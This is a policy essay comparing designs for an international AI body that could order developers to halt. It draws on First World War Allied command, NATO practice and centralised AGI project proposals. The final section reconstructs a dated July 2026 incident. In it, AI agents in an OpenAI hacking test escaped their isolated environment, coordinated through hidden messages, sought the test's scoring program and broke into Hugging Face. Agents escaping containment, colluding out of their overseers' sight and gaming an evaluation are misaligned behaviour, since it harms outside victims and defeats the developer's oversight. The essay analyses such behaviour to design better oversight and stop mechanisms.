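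The institutes have tested models together. In the first exercise, in 2024, American, British and Singaporean staff ran the same tests on Llama 3.1, a model from Meta that anyone could download. Later rounds covered models' behaviour in different languages and the safety of AI agents. These exercises are good practice for agreeing on methods, but the institutes have not shown that they can test an unreleased model together within days.

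In 2024 Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, described the network as more a gathering of separate institutes than an organisation. They proposed three tiers of membership:

| Tier | Who belongs | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Core | Countries with an established institute | Vote, lead working groups and use everything the network shares |
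| Associate | Countries whose work on AI safety is new | Join working groups and use some of what it shares, without a vote |
| Observer | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects |

Chinese experts or university centres could join as associates or observers if the core members would not accept the Chinese government. A small secretariat would have permanent staff from the countries with the most developed institutes, probably Britain and the United States, and rotating staff from one to three others.

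The tiers would make the body faster, since a few well-equipped institutes could confirm a test result while everyone else waited for a summary. But Adan and colleagues expect developers to be less willing to let an institute test their models if it shares the results, and governments to withhold findings that bear on national security. The US government's attempt in September to delay Britain's access to new models suggests that this caution extends to close allies. A secretariat with permanent staff from only those two countries could stop working whenever they fell out.

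### Would frequent meetings just produce talk?

Critics of more meetings usually say that diplomats fill them with speeches and that small countries can't keep up. The AI summits offer some evidence for and against this.

At Seoul in May 2024, companies promised to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, nine months later. Velasco and colleagues give the regular schedule of summits much of the credit for turning early discussions into firm commitments like these. Several of them have worked on AI policy for governments or companies, so they are not neutral, but a deadline in front of governments is a plausible reason for a company to finish a document.

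The Paris summit went worse. About 60 of the more than 100 countries represented signed a vague statement that dealt more with economic opportunity than with safety, as Olson complained in *Paris AI summit's pinky promises aren't enough to keep us safe*. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The gap before Paris was longer than the gap before Seoul, so meeting too often can't explain the result. The host had widened the agenda to include investment, jobs and culture, and a narrower agenda would probably have helped more than a different date.

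The worry about small delegations is better founded. Velasco and colleagues acknowledge that frequent meetings can keep out countries with fewer resources. According to Natorski's *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), only a few states take part actively and continuously in the most important international work on AI, even though there are now many forums for it. A new body that met often would add to the load on small delegations unless it replaced some of those forums.

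How much work more frequent meetings would add depends on their form. Suppose a country sends two officials to each meeting, and each spends a week on preparation and travel. A yearly meeting then takes two weeks of work a year, monthly meetings take 24, and meetings every two weeks take 52, which is more than one full-time job. At that point, posting one delegate permanently at headquarters would take less staff time, and sharing a delegate with neighbouring countries would take even less. Monthly online meetings of technical staff would take far less than either.

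Ministers need to meet only once a year, to settle the budget and decide which dangerous capabilities the body covers. Technical staff could meet online every month to adjust the thresholds, and should cancel the meeting if no one has circulated a proposal a week before. Stop orders need a small board of standing representatives who can vote within a day. Countries without a seat would receive the evidence at the same time as the board and could call the board into session, so that a government with only two AI officials could raise an alarm without attending every meeting. The board and the secretariat should also hold an unannounced drill at least twice a year to check that emergency contacts can be reached.

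## Unified command: who can order a developer to stop

A board can vote for a stop order within a day, but the order takes effect only if someone issues it and whoever controls the developer's computers obeys. Military alliances have long faced this problem, because allies need their armies to act together but few governments like putting their soldiers under a foreign general. Some alliances have solved it with unified command, in which one officer or agency may direct the forces of several members. Researchers have proposed something similar for AI, with one organisation directing the most advanced projects or carrying them out itself.

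### Three powers that "command" can mean

| Power | What its holder decides | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Setting aims | What the members want to achieve and which risks they will accept | Governments agree on capability thresholds |
| Directing projects | Who does which work, when and with what resources | One agency assigns chips and research tasks to several developers |
| Halting a project | Whether a particular activity must stop | An official orders one developer to end a training run |

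A stop order requires only the power to halt work, not the power to manage the developer. In March 2019, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded Boeing's 737 MAX after two crashes, without taking over Boeing or telling airlines which other aircraft to fly. But members must agree on their aims beforehand, so that the official giving the order knows which dangers justify a halt and what would end it.

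Directing developers takes much more than halting them. An agency that directs several developers has to know their staff, methods and plans, and it shares the blame when a project fails. An official who can only halt them needs evidence of a danger and a way to reach the people who run the data centre. Governments are therefore more likely to grant a power to halt than a power to direct. An agency with the power to direct could stop every project with the same fault at once, but a coordinated pause among companies would do that too, without putting anyone in charge of them.

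### The Allies in 1917 and 1918

For the first three years of the First World War, the British, French and Italian armies had no common headquarters. In 1917 the British cabinet secretly put its commander in France, Douglas Haig, under the French general Robert Nivelle for a single offensive. The offensive failed, and part of the French army mutinied. Haig then mounted his own offensive, which also failed (Agnew, *Coalition Warfare*, 1971).

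That autumn German and Austrian troops routed the Italian army at Caporetto. On 7 November the British, French and Italian leaders met at Rapallo, in Italy, and founded the Supreme War Council. They agreed on four main rules:

1. Each country's prime minister and one other minister would sit on the Council, which would meet at least once a month at Versailles.
2. Each government would post a permanent military representative there, with a staff, to study plans and advise the Council between meetings.
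3. National commanders would submit their general war plans to the Council, which could propose changes.
4. The commanders would still answer to their own governments.

The United States soon sent a military representative, General Tasker Bliss. The Council met eight times in its first year, according to The National Archives' *Supreme War Council*, rather than monthly as scheduled.

These rules let the Council set common aims but not give orders to an army. The French prime minister, Paul Painlevé, accepted that London would not yet put British troops under a French supreme commander, although the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, privately liked the idea, according to Greenhalgh (2016), in *Supreme War Council*. Critics feared that politicians would use even this limited Council to interfere in strategy, and the dispute helped to bring down Painlevé's government, according to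 the American Battle Monuments Commission's *The Founding of the Supreme War Council in World War I* (2017).

#### The reserve that never formed

In January 1918 the military representatives recommended a common reserve of troops to send to whichever part of the front the Germans attacked. The Council set up a committee under the French general Ferdinand Foch to run the reserve. It could decide how many divisions each country would give, where they would wait and when to hand them to a national commander. A representative who disagreed could appeal to the Council. On 6 February the committee asked for 13 French, 10 British and 7 Italian divisions.

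Haig replied on 2 March that he could not comply. He and the French commander, Philippe Pétain, had privately agreed to lend each other divisions in an emergency, and neither would give any to a common pool. The committee reported that it could not continue. In London, the British Army Council, which ran the army, had also warned that the new committee would damage the council's responsibilities and status, according to an archive summary from King's College London.

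The committee had written authority over a reserve of 30 divisions, but Haig and Pétain still commanded the troops. Their governments had approved the reserve, but neither forced its general to contribute to it. A stop order would fail in the same way if a host government voted for it and then let its developer decide whether to comply.

#### Doullens and Beauvais

On 21 March the Germans attacked and drove the British and French armies apart. Three days later Pétain told Haig that if the attack continued, French troops would withdraw to the southwest to protect Paris. Haig then telegraphed London to ask for a supreme commander who could overrule Pétain, according to a diary from his headquarters that Agnew quotes. Only three weeks earlier, Haig had refused to give up any divisions.

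British and French leaders met at Doullens on 26 March and asked Foch to coordinate their armies. He sent French divisions to the British part of the front, and within days the German advance had slowed. Coordination still seemed too weak, so the Allies met again on 3 April, this time at Beauvais with the Americans, and gave him more authority.

| Agreement | What the Allies granted | What national commanders kept |
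|---|---|---|
| Rapallo, November 1917 | The Council could review war plans and propose changes | Command of their armies, under their own governments |
| Doullens, 26 March 1918 | Foch could coordinate the British and French armies | Command of their armies |
| Beauvais, 3 April 1918 | Foch had strategic direction of the British, French and American armies on the Western Front | Tactical control, and a right of appeal to their governments |

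Foch could now decide where and when the armies would fight, while each national commander decided how to use his troops there. A commander could appeal to his government if he thought one of Foch's orders endangered his army. The text, which WWI Today reproduces, doesn't specify whether he had to obey while his government considered the appeal.

Lloyd George called the right of appeal a very important reservation when the Allies discussed extending Foch's command to Italy. The Italian prime minister, Vittorio Orlando, still accepted the Beauvais terms only for Italian troops fighting in France. He agreed to no more than coordination for the army in Italy, according to an American diplomatic record from the Office of the Historian.

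Foch's authority survived its first serious disagreements. In July he planned a counter-attack on the Marne, but Haig expected a German attack further north and wanted back a corps he had lent. Pétain also had doubts. Foch went ahead anyway on 18 July, and the attack succeeded, according to DiDomenico's *The Rise and Fall of a Coalition* (2017).

#### Did the Council fail?

Many historians think the Supreme War Council failed. It was supposed to give the Allies a common strategy, yet it couldn't form a reserve, and the Allies accepted a single commander only when they were close to defeat. Bliss complained in December 1917 that the Rapallo plan provided political control when the armies needed military control.

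DiDomenico argues instead that the Council made unified command possible. Through its discussions, the Allies learned that they were short of ships, reserves and coordination among their generals. Once Foch had taken over the fighting, the Council could concentrate on bringing American troops across the Atlantic, and he could plan around the numbers it promised. Greenhalgh also considers control over Allied shipping to be the Council's most significant achievement. Bliss later praised the Council for making each government take the others' interests into account when considering problems.

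Each account is right, but about different powers. The Council failed at directing armies and did better at setting priorities and allocating ships. There is less evidence that it led to Foch's appointment. Haig changed his mind because of the German attack, and the leaders at Doullens might well have chosen a supreme commander that week even if the Council had never met. But the Council had given Foch months of practice working with Allied politicians, which probably made him easier to accept.

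### What NATO governments hand over

NATO has had a supreme commander in Europe since 1951, always an American officer. Governments lend the commander troops on terms that NATO's doctrine defines precisely.

| Authority | What it covers | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Full command | Every kind of order, including discipline and administration | Always the home country |
| Operational command | Giving missions to units, deploying them and reassigning them | A NATO commander, if the home country agrees |
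| Operational control | Directing units for a particular task, usually with limits on time or place | A NATO commander, if the home country agrees |

A government transfers authority over particular units and can take them back. A NATO commander with operational control of a tank battalion may send it to guard a bridge, but he can't split the battalion up for other purposes, promote its officers or stop its government from calling it home.

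#### Pristina airport, 1999

In June 1999, after bombing Yugoslavia, NATO moved troops into Kosovo. About 200 Russian soldiers from the peacekeeping force in Bosnia reached the airport at Pristina first. NATO's supreme commander, the American general Wesley Clark, wanted to block the runways so that Russia couldn't fly in more troops. Michael Jackson, the British general in charge of NATO's force in Kosovo, refused and told Clark he wasn't going to start a third world war for him.

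Both men called their superiors at home. The British government supported Jackson, and the US government didn't insist on blocking the runways, so they stayed open. Russia couldn't send many reinforcements anyway, because Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria refused to let its aircraft cross their territory. Within a week Russia and the United States had agreed on a role for the Russian troops.

Clark was Jackson's superior in NATO, but Britain controlled Jackson's career and his soldiers. Their dispute went to the British and American governments, much as an appeal would have in 1918, and it ended when the two governments agreed. If they had disagreed, NATO would have had no way to make Jackson obey.

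#### National caveats in Afghanistan

Governments can also refuse some orders in advance through national caveats, which limit what a common commander may do with their contributions. NATO commanded the international force in Afghanistan from 2003 to 2014, and many contingents arrived with caveats. German troops, for instance, stayed mostly in the north, which was quieter for much of the war, while the Americans, British, Canadians and Dutch did much of the fighting in the south. Other caveats restricted night operations or required troops to call their capital before an attack.

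David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman studied these limits in *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), partly through interviews with officers and officials. They found that political systems explained much of the difference between countries, and more than public opinion or the threat from terrorism did. Coalition governments tended to impose tighter limits, because several parties had to agree on the mission and any of them might bring the government down over casualties. Coalitions further to the left were usually stricter. Where a president or a single party governed, the limits depended largely on the leader's views. France, for example, loosened its restrictions after Nicolas Sarkozy replaced Jacques Chirac as president in 2007.

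Auerswald and Saideman describe how governments, besides writing caveats, chose cautious officers, required them to report home often, and gave a senior officer in each contingent a "red card" to refuse an order. A charter that banned written caveats would therefore achieve little, because a reluctant government has other ways to limit what it contributes.

Caveats probably also brought in some countries that would otherwise have stayed out of the mission. A charter could let members attach caveats to their promise to cooperate with stop orders, provided they publish them when they join. For example, a government might insist that hospitals keep access to a halted model. The other members could then judge whether that government's promise was still worth having.

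### One project instead of many

Three proposals would put frontier development itself under one organisation. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international laboratory that would be the only place in the world allowed to build advanced AI. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do.) Forethought has drafted a plan for a project owned by a group of mostly democratic countries. *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes that the United States and China merge their best developers.

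| | MAGIC | Forethought's project | Joint US-China laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directs it | Not specified | Governments, with votes in proportion to investment; the United States has 52% | Not specified; both governments pay for it |
| Who can overrule the managers | Not specified | The United States on most questions; a larger majority on major ones | Not specified |
| What limits abuse | Vetted research and shared benefits | Data centres in several countries, kill switches and divided control of the models | Each country gets its own version and about half of the computing power for running it |

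#### The Multinational AGI Consortium

Member governments would order cloud companies to block any training run outside MAGIC that used more than 10²⁴ operations, and would control the supply of advanced chips. MAGIC would begin with models at about the level of GPT-4, which no one else could legally train because GPT-4's training run was far above the limit. It would try to build versions that it could prove to be safe, and would move on to more capable models only if it succeeded. Otherwise, it would stop and wait for a breakthrough.

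The plan gives MAGIC's members a way to stop every other developer, but it doesn't describe how they would stop MAGIC itself. The plan includes no governing board, voting rule or appeals process. *Taking control* (2023), a related proposal, would have world leaders and AI experts decide when development is safe, but it doesn't explain how they would decide or what would happen if they disagreed.

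MAGIC's security rules could make this gap worse. Staff would work in separate teams on an isolated network, sign secrecy agreements backed by prison sentences, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. These rules would help keep out spies but make it hard for a worried researcher to warn anyone outside. Most member countries would have given up frontier development without being able to see what MAGIC was doing. At a minimum, the charter would need to provide for inspectors who don't work for MAGIC and a protected way for staff to reach them.

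Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that a single laboratory could slow safety research by reducing the variety of approaches. As an alternative, they suggest a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. They leave open whether governments would agree to any of this.

#### Forethought's international project

Forethought's far more detailed plan adapts Intelsat's weighted voting and has nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI, and members would need the project's approval for any other training run above 10²⁷ operations.

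The United States would own 52% of the project and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would be reserved for countries that keep to the project's rules, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other countries and companies in stages. Most decisions need a simple majority of votes, so the United States could take them alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values that guide its behaviour, need two thirds of the votes and the support of two thirds of the founders. Six of the nine founders would have to agree, so any four could block a major decision.

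Without the requirement for six founders, the United States could take major decisions alone, because companies that buy shares get no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold the other 77%, and the American share of the votes would be 52/77, or 67.5%, which is just over two thirds. The same would be true at the beginning, before anyone had bought the remaining shares. Forethought's summary of the plan includes the six-founder requirement, but the draft treaty text leaves it out, so a drafter who copied that text could give one country complete control by mistake.

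Pausing a training run isn't on the list of major decisions. Members could set conditions for a pause in the safety policy, which they would adopt by a two-thirds vote, but otherwise the United States could decide whether a run continued.

The United States would do most of the directing, but the other founders would have a different way to stop the project. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought wants the switches mainly as a defence against an American takeover of the project.

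If one founder could use the switches alone, mistakes and blackmail would be a serious problem. If each of the nine founders had an independent 5% chance of misusing them in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.95⁹, or about 37%. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce the chance of misuse to about 7%. This would make the founders only slightly less likely to stop a real danger. If each had a 60% chance of recognising it, at least two of the nine would do so 99.6% of the time. Allies often make the same mistakes, so the real figures would be less reassuring, but requiring a second founder still looks worthwhile.

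Forethought suspects that the United States would reject the switches. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only its own. A country with 5% of them could leave the project with its share of the computing power, but it couldn't stop a dangerous run.

The project would also encrypt its models and divide the key among the founders. Shamir's secret sharing can split a key into nine parts so that any six can rebuild it and any five reveal nothing. This would stop a single government from taking a stored model. Encryption protects less once the founders unlock a model to run it, because whoever controls the machines may be able to copy the model.

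Forethought calls its arrangement interim, and governments would have to replace it within five years of achieving AGI, or by 2045 if that comes first. But a project with a monopoly on the world's most powerful technology might be hard to replace on schedule. Forethought has become more hesitant about the idea, partly because it now thinks ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to make AI systems behave as intended.

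#### A joint US-China laboratory

Goldstein and Salib imagine a merger of, for example, OpenAI and DeepSeek. The American and Chinese governments would put their AI investments into the new laboratory so that it stayed ahead of every other developer. It would build one basic model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. Each country would also get roughly half of the computing power for running models, because a model is of little use to a government that can run far fewer copies than its rival.

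Each government would have less reason to race, since it would already have the best model available. Neither could use the laboratory to dominate the other as long as both received the same technology. The arrangement would not protect anyone else from the two countries.

The proposal doesn't cover who would manage the laboratory or settle a dispute between the governments. If either government could halt the work alone, it could stop projects to win concessions, as it could on an Executive Council where both have a veto. If both had to agree to halt the work, an American government that saw a danger would have to persuade Beijing first, and vice versa.

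A long halt would also undermine the laboratory's purpose. The laboratory reassures both governments only while it is the best in the world, and other developers could overtake it during a pause. Each government might then suspect the other of secretly having a better model. The laboratory could stop for longer only if the two countries also halted rivals on their own territory, which would require the stop orders that the merger was partly meant to make unnecessary.

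### The case for several supervised developers

The main objection to all three plans is that they concentrate power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines this objection most fully. A single project would leave fewer outside experts with the skill and motive to expose wrongdoing. Without competitors, it would also have less reason to sell its best models widely, so everyone else would fall further behind. And it would work more closely with the government, so each would be a weaker check on the other.

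One danger is that a few people could secretly train the project's AI to be loyal to them and use it to seize power. Rival developers with similar technology might notice or resist, but a single project would have no such rivals. Its founders could write checks and balances into its rules, but those in charge could later ignore them, whereas a company can't simply remove its competitors. Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western development would do more harm than good, though it stresses how uncertain this is.

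International control partly answers the objection. A reader of Forethought's plan replied that if several countries share power over a project, no one government can easily take it over. The reader added that private competition may also end with one dominant company, or with a few chief executives who think alike. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on members being able to stop the project. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) warns that a successful global project could become powerful relative to any single member country. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which is about an American government project, warns that an incautious or insecure project could harm national security more than the present arrangement does.

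Having several developers also carries risk. Suppose, to use invented figures, that each of five developers has an independent 2% chance of a catastrophic failure in a given year. The chance that at least one fails is then about 9.6%, so a single project would be safer unless its risk were nearly five times that of each developer. Its risk might be lower if it had no one to race, or much higher if its secrecy hid mistakes that an outsider would have caught. No one has good estimates of the real figures.

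Forethought suggests a middle course, in which several companies continue to compete but need a central body's approval to train a significantly more capable model. Governments could also make the leading company sell cheap access to models close to its best, so that rivals and the public didn't fall too far behind. The central body could refuse or halt projects but would not direct them. It would have no models of its own to misuse, but it could still favour one company over another, and it would need inspectors and voting rules, as a single project would.

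Supervised competition is the better starting point for a body whose main task is to coordinate safety decisions. It requires far less from governments than merging their leading companies, and members can correct a bad decision more easily than they could dismantle a global monopoly. The case for a single project would be stronger if inspectors couldn't keep up with several developers, or if racing continued despite the approvals.

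### How far the military comparison holds

The Allies gave Foch his powers while a German army was advancing on Amiens. A serious AI accident might similarly push governments to accept a unified command, but they could also blame one another. The danger would come partly from their own companies, and each government might still see the other country as the greater threat.

Foch's later career supports this doubt. Once the armistice of November 1918 ended the threat that had united them, the Allies wanted different things from Germany. DiDomenico writes that Foch increasingly favoured French policy and lost the other Allies' confidence as a result. In January 1923, after disagreements with France, the United States decided to withdraw its remaining troops from the Rhineland. An official with the power to halt AI developers would be more widely trusted if they came from a country with no frontier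 developer.

A stop order also requires a different kind of sacrifice. When Haig lent troops to Foch, Britain shared in the victory they helped to win, but a government that halts its leading developer may let a rival take the lead. Even with a common enemy, Haig gave up nothing until his own army was in danger, and governments will probably resist a stop order at least as hard.

The military case for letting subordinates refuse orders is weaker for AI. Jackson's refusal to block the runways avoided a dangerous confrontation, whereas a developer that refuses to stop continues the dangerous activity. However, switching off a model that banks or hospitals use to defend their networks could cause damage. A stop order should therefore be able to halt training or new releases while leaving essential services running, and developers should have to build the means to do this in advance.

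Companies are easier to command than armies because a government can normally compel a company on its territory, as Washington did when Anthropic switched off two models in June. No one could have forced Britain to obey Foch. A developer also can't move a large data centre abroad quickly, and the company that runs the building can cut off the developer's access. The comparison with Foch or NATO's supreme commander therefore applies mainly to the body's relations with governments. It applies fully if the developer is a state or military project, because the home government would then be ordering itself to stop.

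The Council's success with shipping may be a better model than Foch's command. Governments that wouldn't give up their divisions still let a common organisation decide how to use scarce ships. AI developers all need advanced chips, so a body that allocated some of the supply, or could ask members to withhold it, would have influence over developers without directing their research. But the Allies all needed more ships in France, while the United States is trying to keep its best chips away from China.

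NATO's transfer of authority is the easiest part to copy. Each host government could pass a law giving the body a narrow form of operational control, limited to halting a specified activity for up to 30 days. The government would keep every other power over its developers. The body would send an order to a duty officer in the host country, who would have to pass it to both the developer and the data centre's operator within an hour. The law should require both to obey during any appeal, a point the Beauvais agreement left unclear. Without such a law, the duty officer would have to get the government's permission before passing on the order.

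## A trial run: the July 2026 Hugging Face incident under four designs

A drafter can test a charter before signing it by working out, date by date, what it would have allowed during a real emergency. The Hugging Face break-in is a good case because OpenAI, Hugging Face and an outside investigator have published dated accounts of it.

### The dated record

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into computer systems. It switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and ran them as agents in an environment meant to cut them off from the internet and from one another. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR concluded that the agents were mainly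 trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked. Many of the agents had tasks they could not complete honestly.

Most of the dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Agents in a training run start leaving messages for one another | Nobody at OpenAI until late May |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet without permission | One internal team |
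| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the agents' activity, and they advise that the test can continue | The staff on call |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after agents take over and overload an internal server | The security team |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | Nobody |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, within days |
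| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | The public, but not whose agents did it |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and starts stopping the test at 17:37 | OpenAI, which doesn't yet see the connection |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | The two companies |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its part in the attack | The public |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the model mainly responsible | OpenAI |
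| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down another version of that model, and METR's first visit begins | OpenAI and METR |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports | The public |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest training run | The public, from 1 September |

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in one type of training for models the company planned to release, but not the day the pause began. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026) reports that Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents of its own that came to light in late July.

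OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's explanation in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) is that the leaders handling the July incident did not realise agents had built a shared message board, although another team had seen them using it in May.

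The first public account also needed correcting. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that a pre-release model had taken part and that the models were trying to get the test's solutions. A week later it said that this model was a research prototype it had never meant to release, and in August METR's findings suggested that the models were seeking the scoring program rather than the solutions. A board that met on 21 July would have had enough information to order a halt but not to write good conditions for ending it.

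### Assumptions

The same assumptions apply to all four designs unless the text says otherwise:

- The body is already working in May 2026, the United States is a member or hosts the companies that are, and the body has the legal power to stop a developer. No existing body has all of this.
- Events happen as they really did until the first stop order.
- OpenAI sends the body a confidential report on 20 July, the day it told Hugging Face. It has no duty to report anything earlier.
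- A body that can act without a meeting takes one day to check the report and issue an order.
- The order halts all training and testing of the two models involved. It doesn't affect the version of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two, that customers were using with its safeguards on.
- OpenAI obeys, its government doesn't object, and the warning is true.

Each design also needs its own details. The annual council's 30 members are the United States and the 29 countries that first signed the WAICO agreement. The council uses WAICO's voting rule and meets every 16 July, the anniversary of the signing. It receives no confidential reports, so its members learn about the incident from the news.

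The two-power council has the bodies and vetoes from the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but not its limits on training, which would have banned models like these. Under the third design, a US regulator licenses OpenAI and can suspend the licence. An international organisation certifies the regulator and needs 90 days for a special audit. In the company association, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI have all hired the same auditor. An escape counts as a failed test, and the auditor then tells all five companies to pause similar models.

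### Results

The last two rows of the table change one assumption each, as explained further below.

| | Annual council | Two-power council | Certified national regulators | Company association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who learns of it, and when | All members, from the news on 21 July | The technical body and both governments, 20 July | The US regulator, 20 July; other governments, 21 July | The auditor, 20 July; the other developers, 21 July |
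| Who can start a decision | Nobody before the next yearly meeting | The technical body, without a meeting | The regulator, without a meeting | The auditor, without a meeting |
| Earliest stop order | 16 July 2027 | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 | 21 July 2026 |
| Votes needed | Consensus, or else 14 votes if 20 members attend and 20 if all 30 do | None | None | None |
| Who carries it out | The US government | OpenAI and the US government, with inspectors from both countries | The US regulator | Each company |
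| Who can block it | 11 members if all 30 vote | The United States or China | The US government or a court | A company that breaks its contract, or a court |
| How work resumes | Another vote | The technical body lifts the pause, but a new run needs both countries' permission | The regulator restores the licence | The auditor approves the repairs |
| If Washington objects | No halt before July 2027, and perhaps none then | No halt | No halt; other countries can respond from 19 October | The halt can go ahead |
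| If the warning is false | No halt | One developer stops for 10 days | One developer stops for 10 days | Five developers stop for 10 days each |

### Where the designs differ

Three of the designs produce an order on the same day because each has someone who can act without a meeting. The annual council meets a few days too early, on 16 July, when Hugging Face has just announced the attack but nobody knows whose agents were responsible. Its next meeting is 360 days after OpenAI's public admission. An emergency session on two weeks' notice would not begin until 4 August, ten days after OpenAI had stopped the main model on its own.

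Even an order on 21 July would have come too late to protect Hugging Face. The break-in had ended on 13 July, and OpenAI had begun stopping the test on 19 July. The order would have brought the complete halt forward four days, from 25 July to 21 July. That would have had some benefit, since OpenAI was still finding versions of the model to shut down on 29 July, but it is a small benefit to get from an international organisation.

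A duty to report earlier incidents could have achieved much more. If OpenAI had been required to report within a day any case of agents getting around its controls, the body would have heard about the server incident by 6 July. The body could then have issued an order on 7 July, the day the tests resumed and four days before the break-in. Any of the three faster designs could have done this, so the reporting rule matters more here than which of the three is chosen.

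They probably would not have used the chance. A report on 6 July would have described damage to an internal server, with no outside victim. OpenAI's own staff thought the problem was fixed, and a regulator who read their report would probably have agreed. An automatic two-day halt would have run out on 9 July. The body would have needed someone to ask how the agents had shared what they knew, and to search the training records for earlier signs of it.

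OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team between those dates, more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, but even if it is right, a body that took a full day to check the alert would have issued its order at about the time the agents broke in. The developer therefore has to stop first, and the body can then decide whether the stop should continue.

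The two-power council might have noticed the first messages in May, because they appeared in a training run and its inspectors watch those. But the inspectors would have had to read what the agents wrote, and OpenAI's own staff took two weeks to spot the messages. The break-in itself happened during a test. Scher and colleagues would allow the use of existing models and monitor chips partly to distinguish it from the training of new ones, so a test like this could look harmless to the inspectors.

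Only the association routinely warns the other developers. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, 2026) reports that a model Meta was developing also hacked an outside system after a testing company made a configuration error. Meta disclosed this in early August, and Anthropic's incidents became public in late July. A notice on 21 July might have led both companies to check their test environments a week or two sooner, although it could have come too late to prevent the incidents. A national regulator could send the same notice to the developers it licenses, but a Chinese company would have to learn of the incident from the news.

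The designs differ most over how work resumes. If the annual council ordered a halt in July 2027 without an end date, it couldn't lift the halt until July 2028. The two-power council's technical body could end the pause by itself, but if OpenAI's largest run counted as new, Chinese inspectors could refuse permission for it indefinitely from 28 August. The US regulator would have no such conflict with OpenAI, but it might be too lenient with an important American company. The association's auditor would face pressure from five clients who all wanted to resume work.

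In reality, OpenAI decided for itself. METR's investigation did not cover the planned repairs, so no one could tell from its report whether it was safe to restart the large run two days later. The security company CrowdStrike helped identify improvements, but OpenAI had hired it to assist OpenAI's lawyers. Under all four designs, someone other than OpenAI would at least have made this decision.

### If Washington objects

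Suppose the US government opposes the order on 21 July, perhaps because it fears China will catch up. Suppose also that OpenAI does only what a law or contract requires, though in July it did more.

The annual council could still outvote the United States in 2027. Magliveras writes that a member must give at least a year's notice before leaving WAICO, so the United States would remain formally bound well after the vote. But the council would need American officials to enforce the order, and it has no penalty for a government that does nothing.

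In the two-power council, an American veto would have ended the pause at once. If the charter had delayed the veto's effect by 30 days, OpenAI would have had to stop until 20 August. That would have covered its two-week pause and most of the repair work. But OpenAI wasn't ready to restart its largest run until 28 August, so Washington could have allowed the run to start eight days too early.

The national regulator would not issue the order. The international auditors could begin work on 21 July and withdraw the country's certificate on 19 October, more than seven weeks after the real restart. Other governments would then have to decide whether to cut off American AI products over a three-month-old incident.

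The association holds up best because its contracts don't depend on the US government's agreement. However, OpenAI and Anthropic paused that summer only after problems with their own models. A government that objected strongly could also bring an antitrust case, and a court might suspend the contracts.

A government may also have to decide with little information. In August, a White House official said OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" that it would delay its Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). American lawmakers were still preparing an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office. If the body receives the developer's reports but the home government doesn't, the government may object to an order because it hasn't seen the reasons for it. The body should send the home government its evidence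 when it issues the order.

### If the warning is false

The agents used Hugging Face passwords and keys that were already exposed on the internet, so an unrelated attacker could have found the same ones. Suppose one did, and OpenAI's report of 20 July is an honest mistake. Reviewers then establish this on 31 July, the day METR's first visit actually ended.

The annual council never acts, so it does no harm. The two-power council and the national regulator each stop one developer for 10 days. The association stops five developers for 10 days each, a total of 50 developer-days. If it stopped only one and asked the other four to check their own test environments, which might take two days each, the total would be 10 + 4 × 2 = 18 developer-days. Those four would still get most of the benefit of the warning.

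A rule OpenAI has used internally since August is a useful model for handling doubtful alarms. When the company's monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and should pause the activity if they can't. The rule puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, and an alarm that is easy to disprove causes almost no disruption.

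An international body couldn't work that fast. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. It had to examine about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable. After the earlier visits, it pointed out gaps in the data, which OpenAI later helped to fill. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, though a narrower first one would be quicker.

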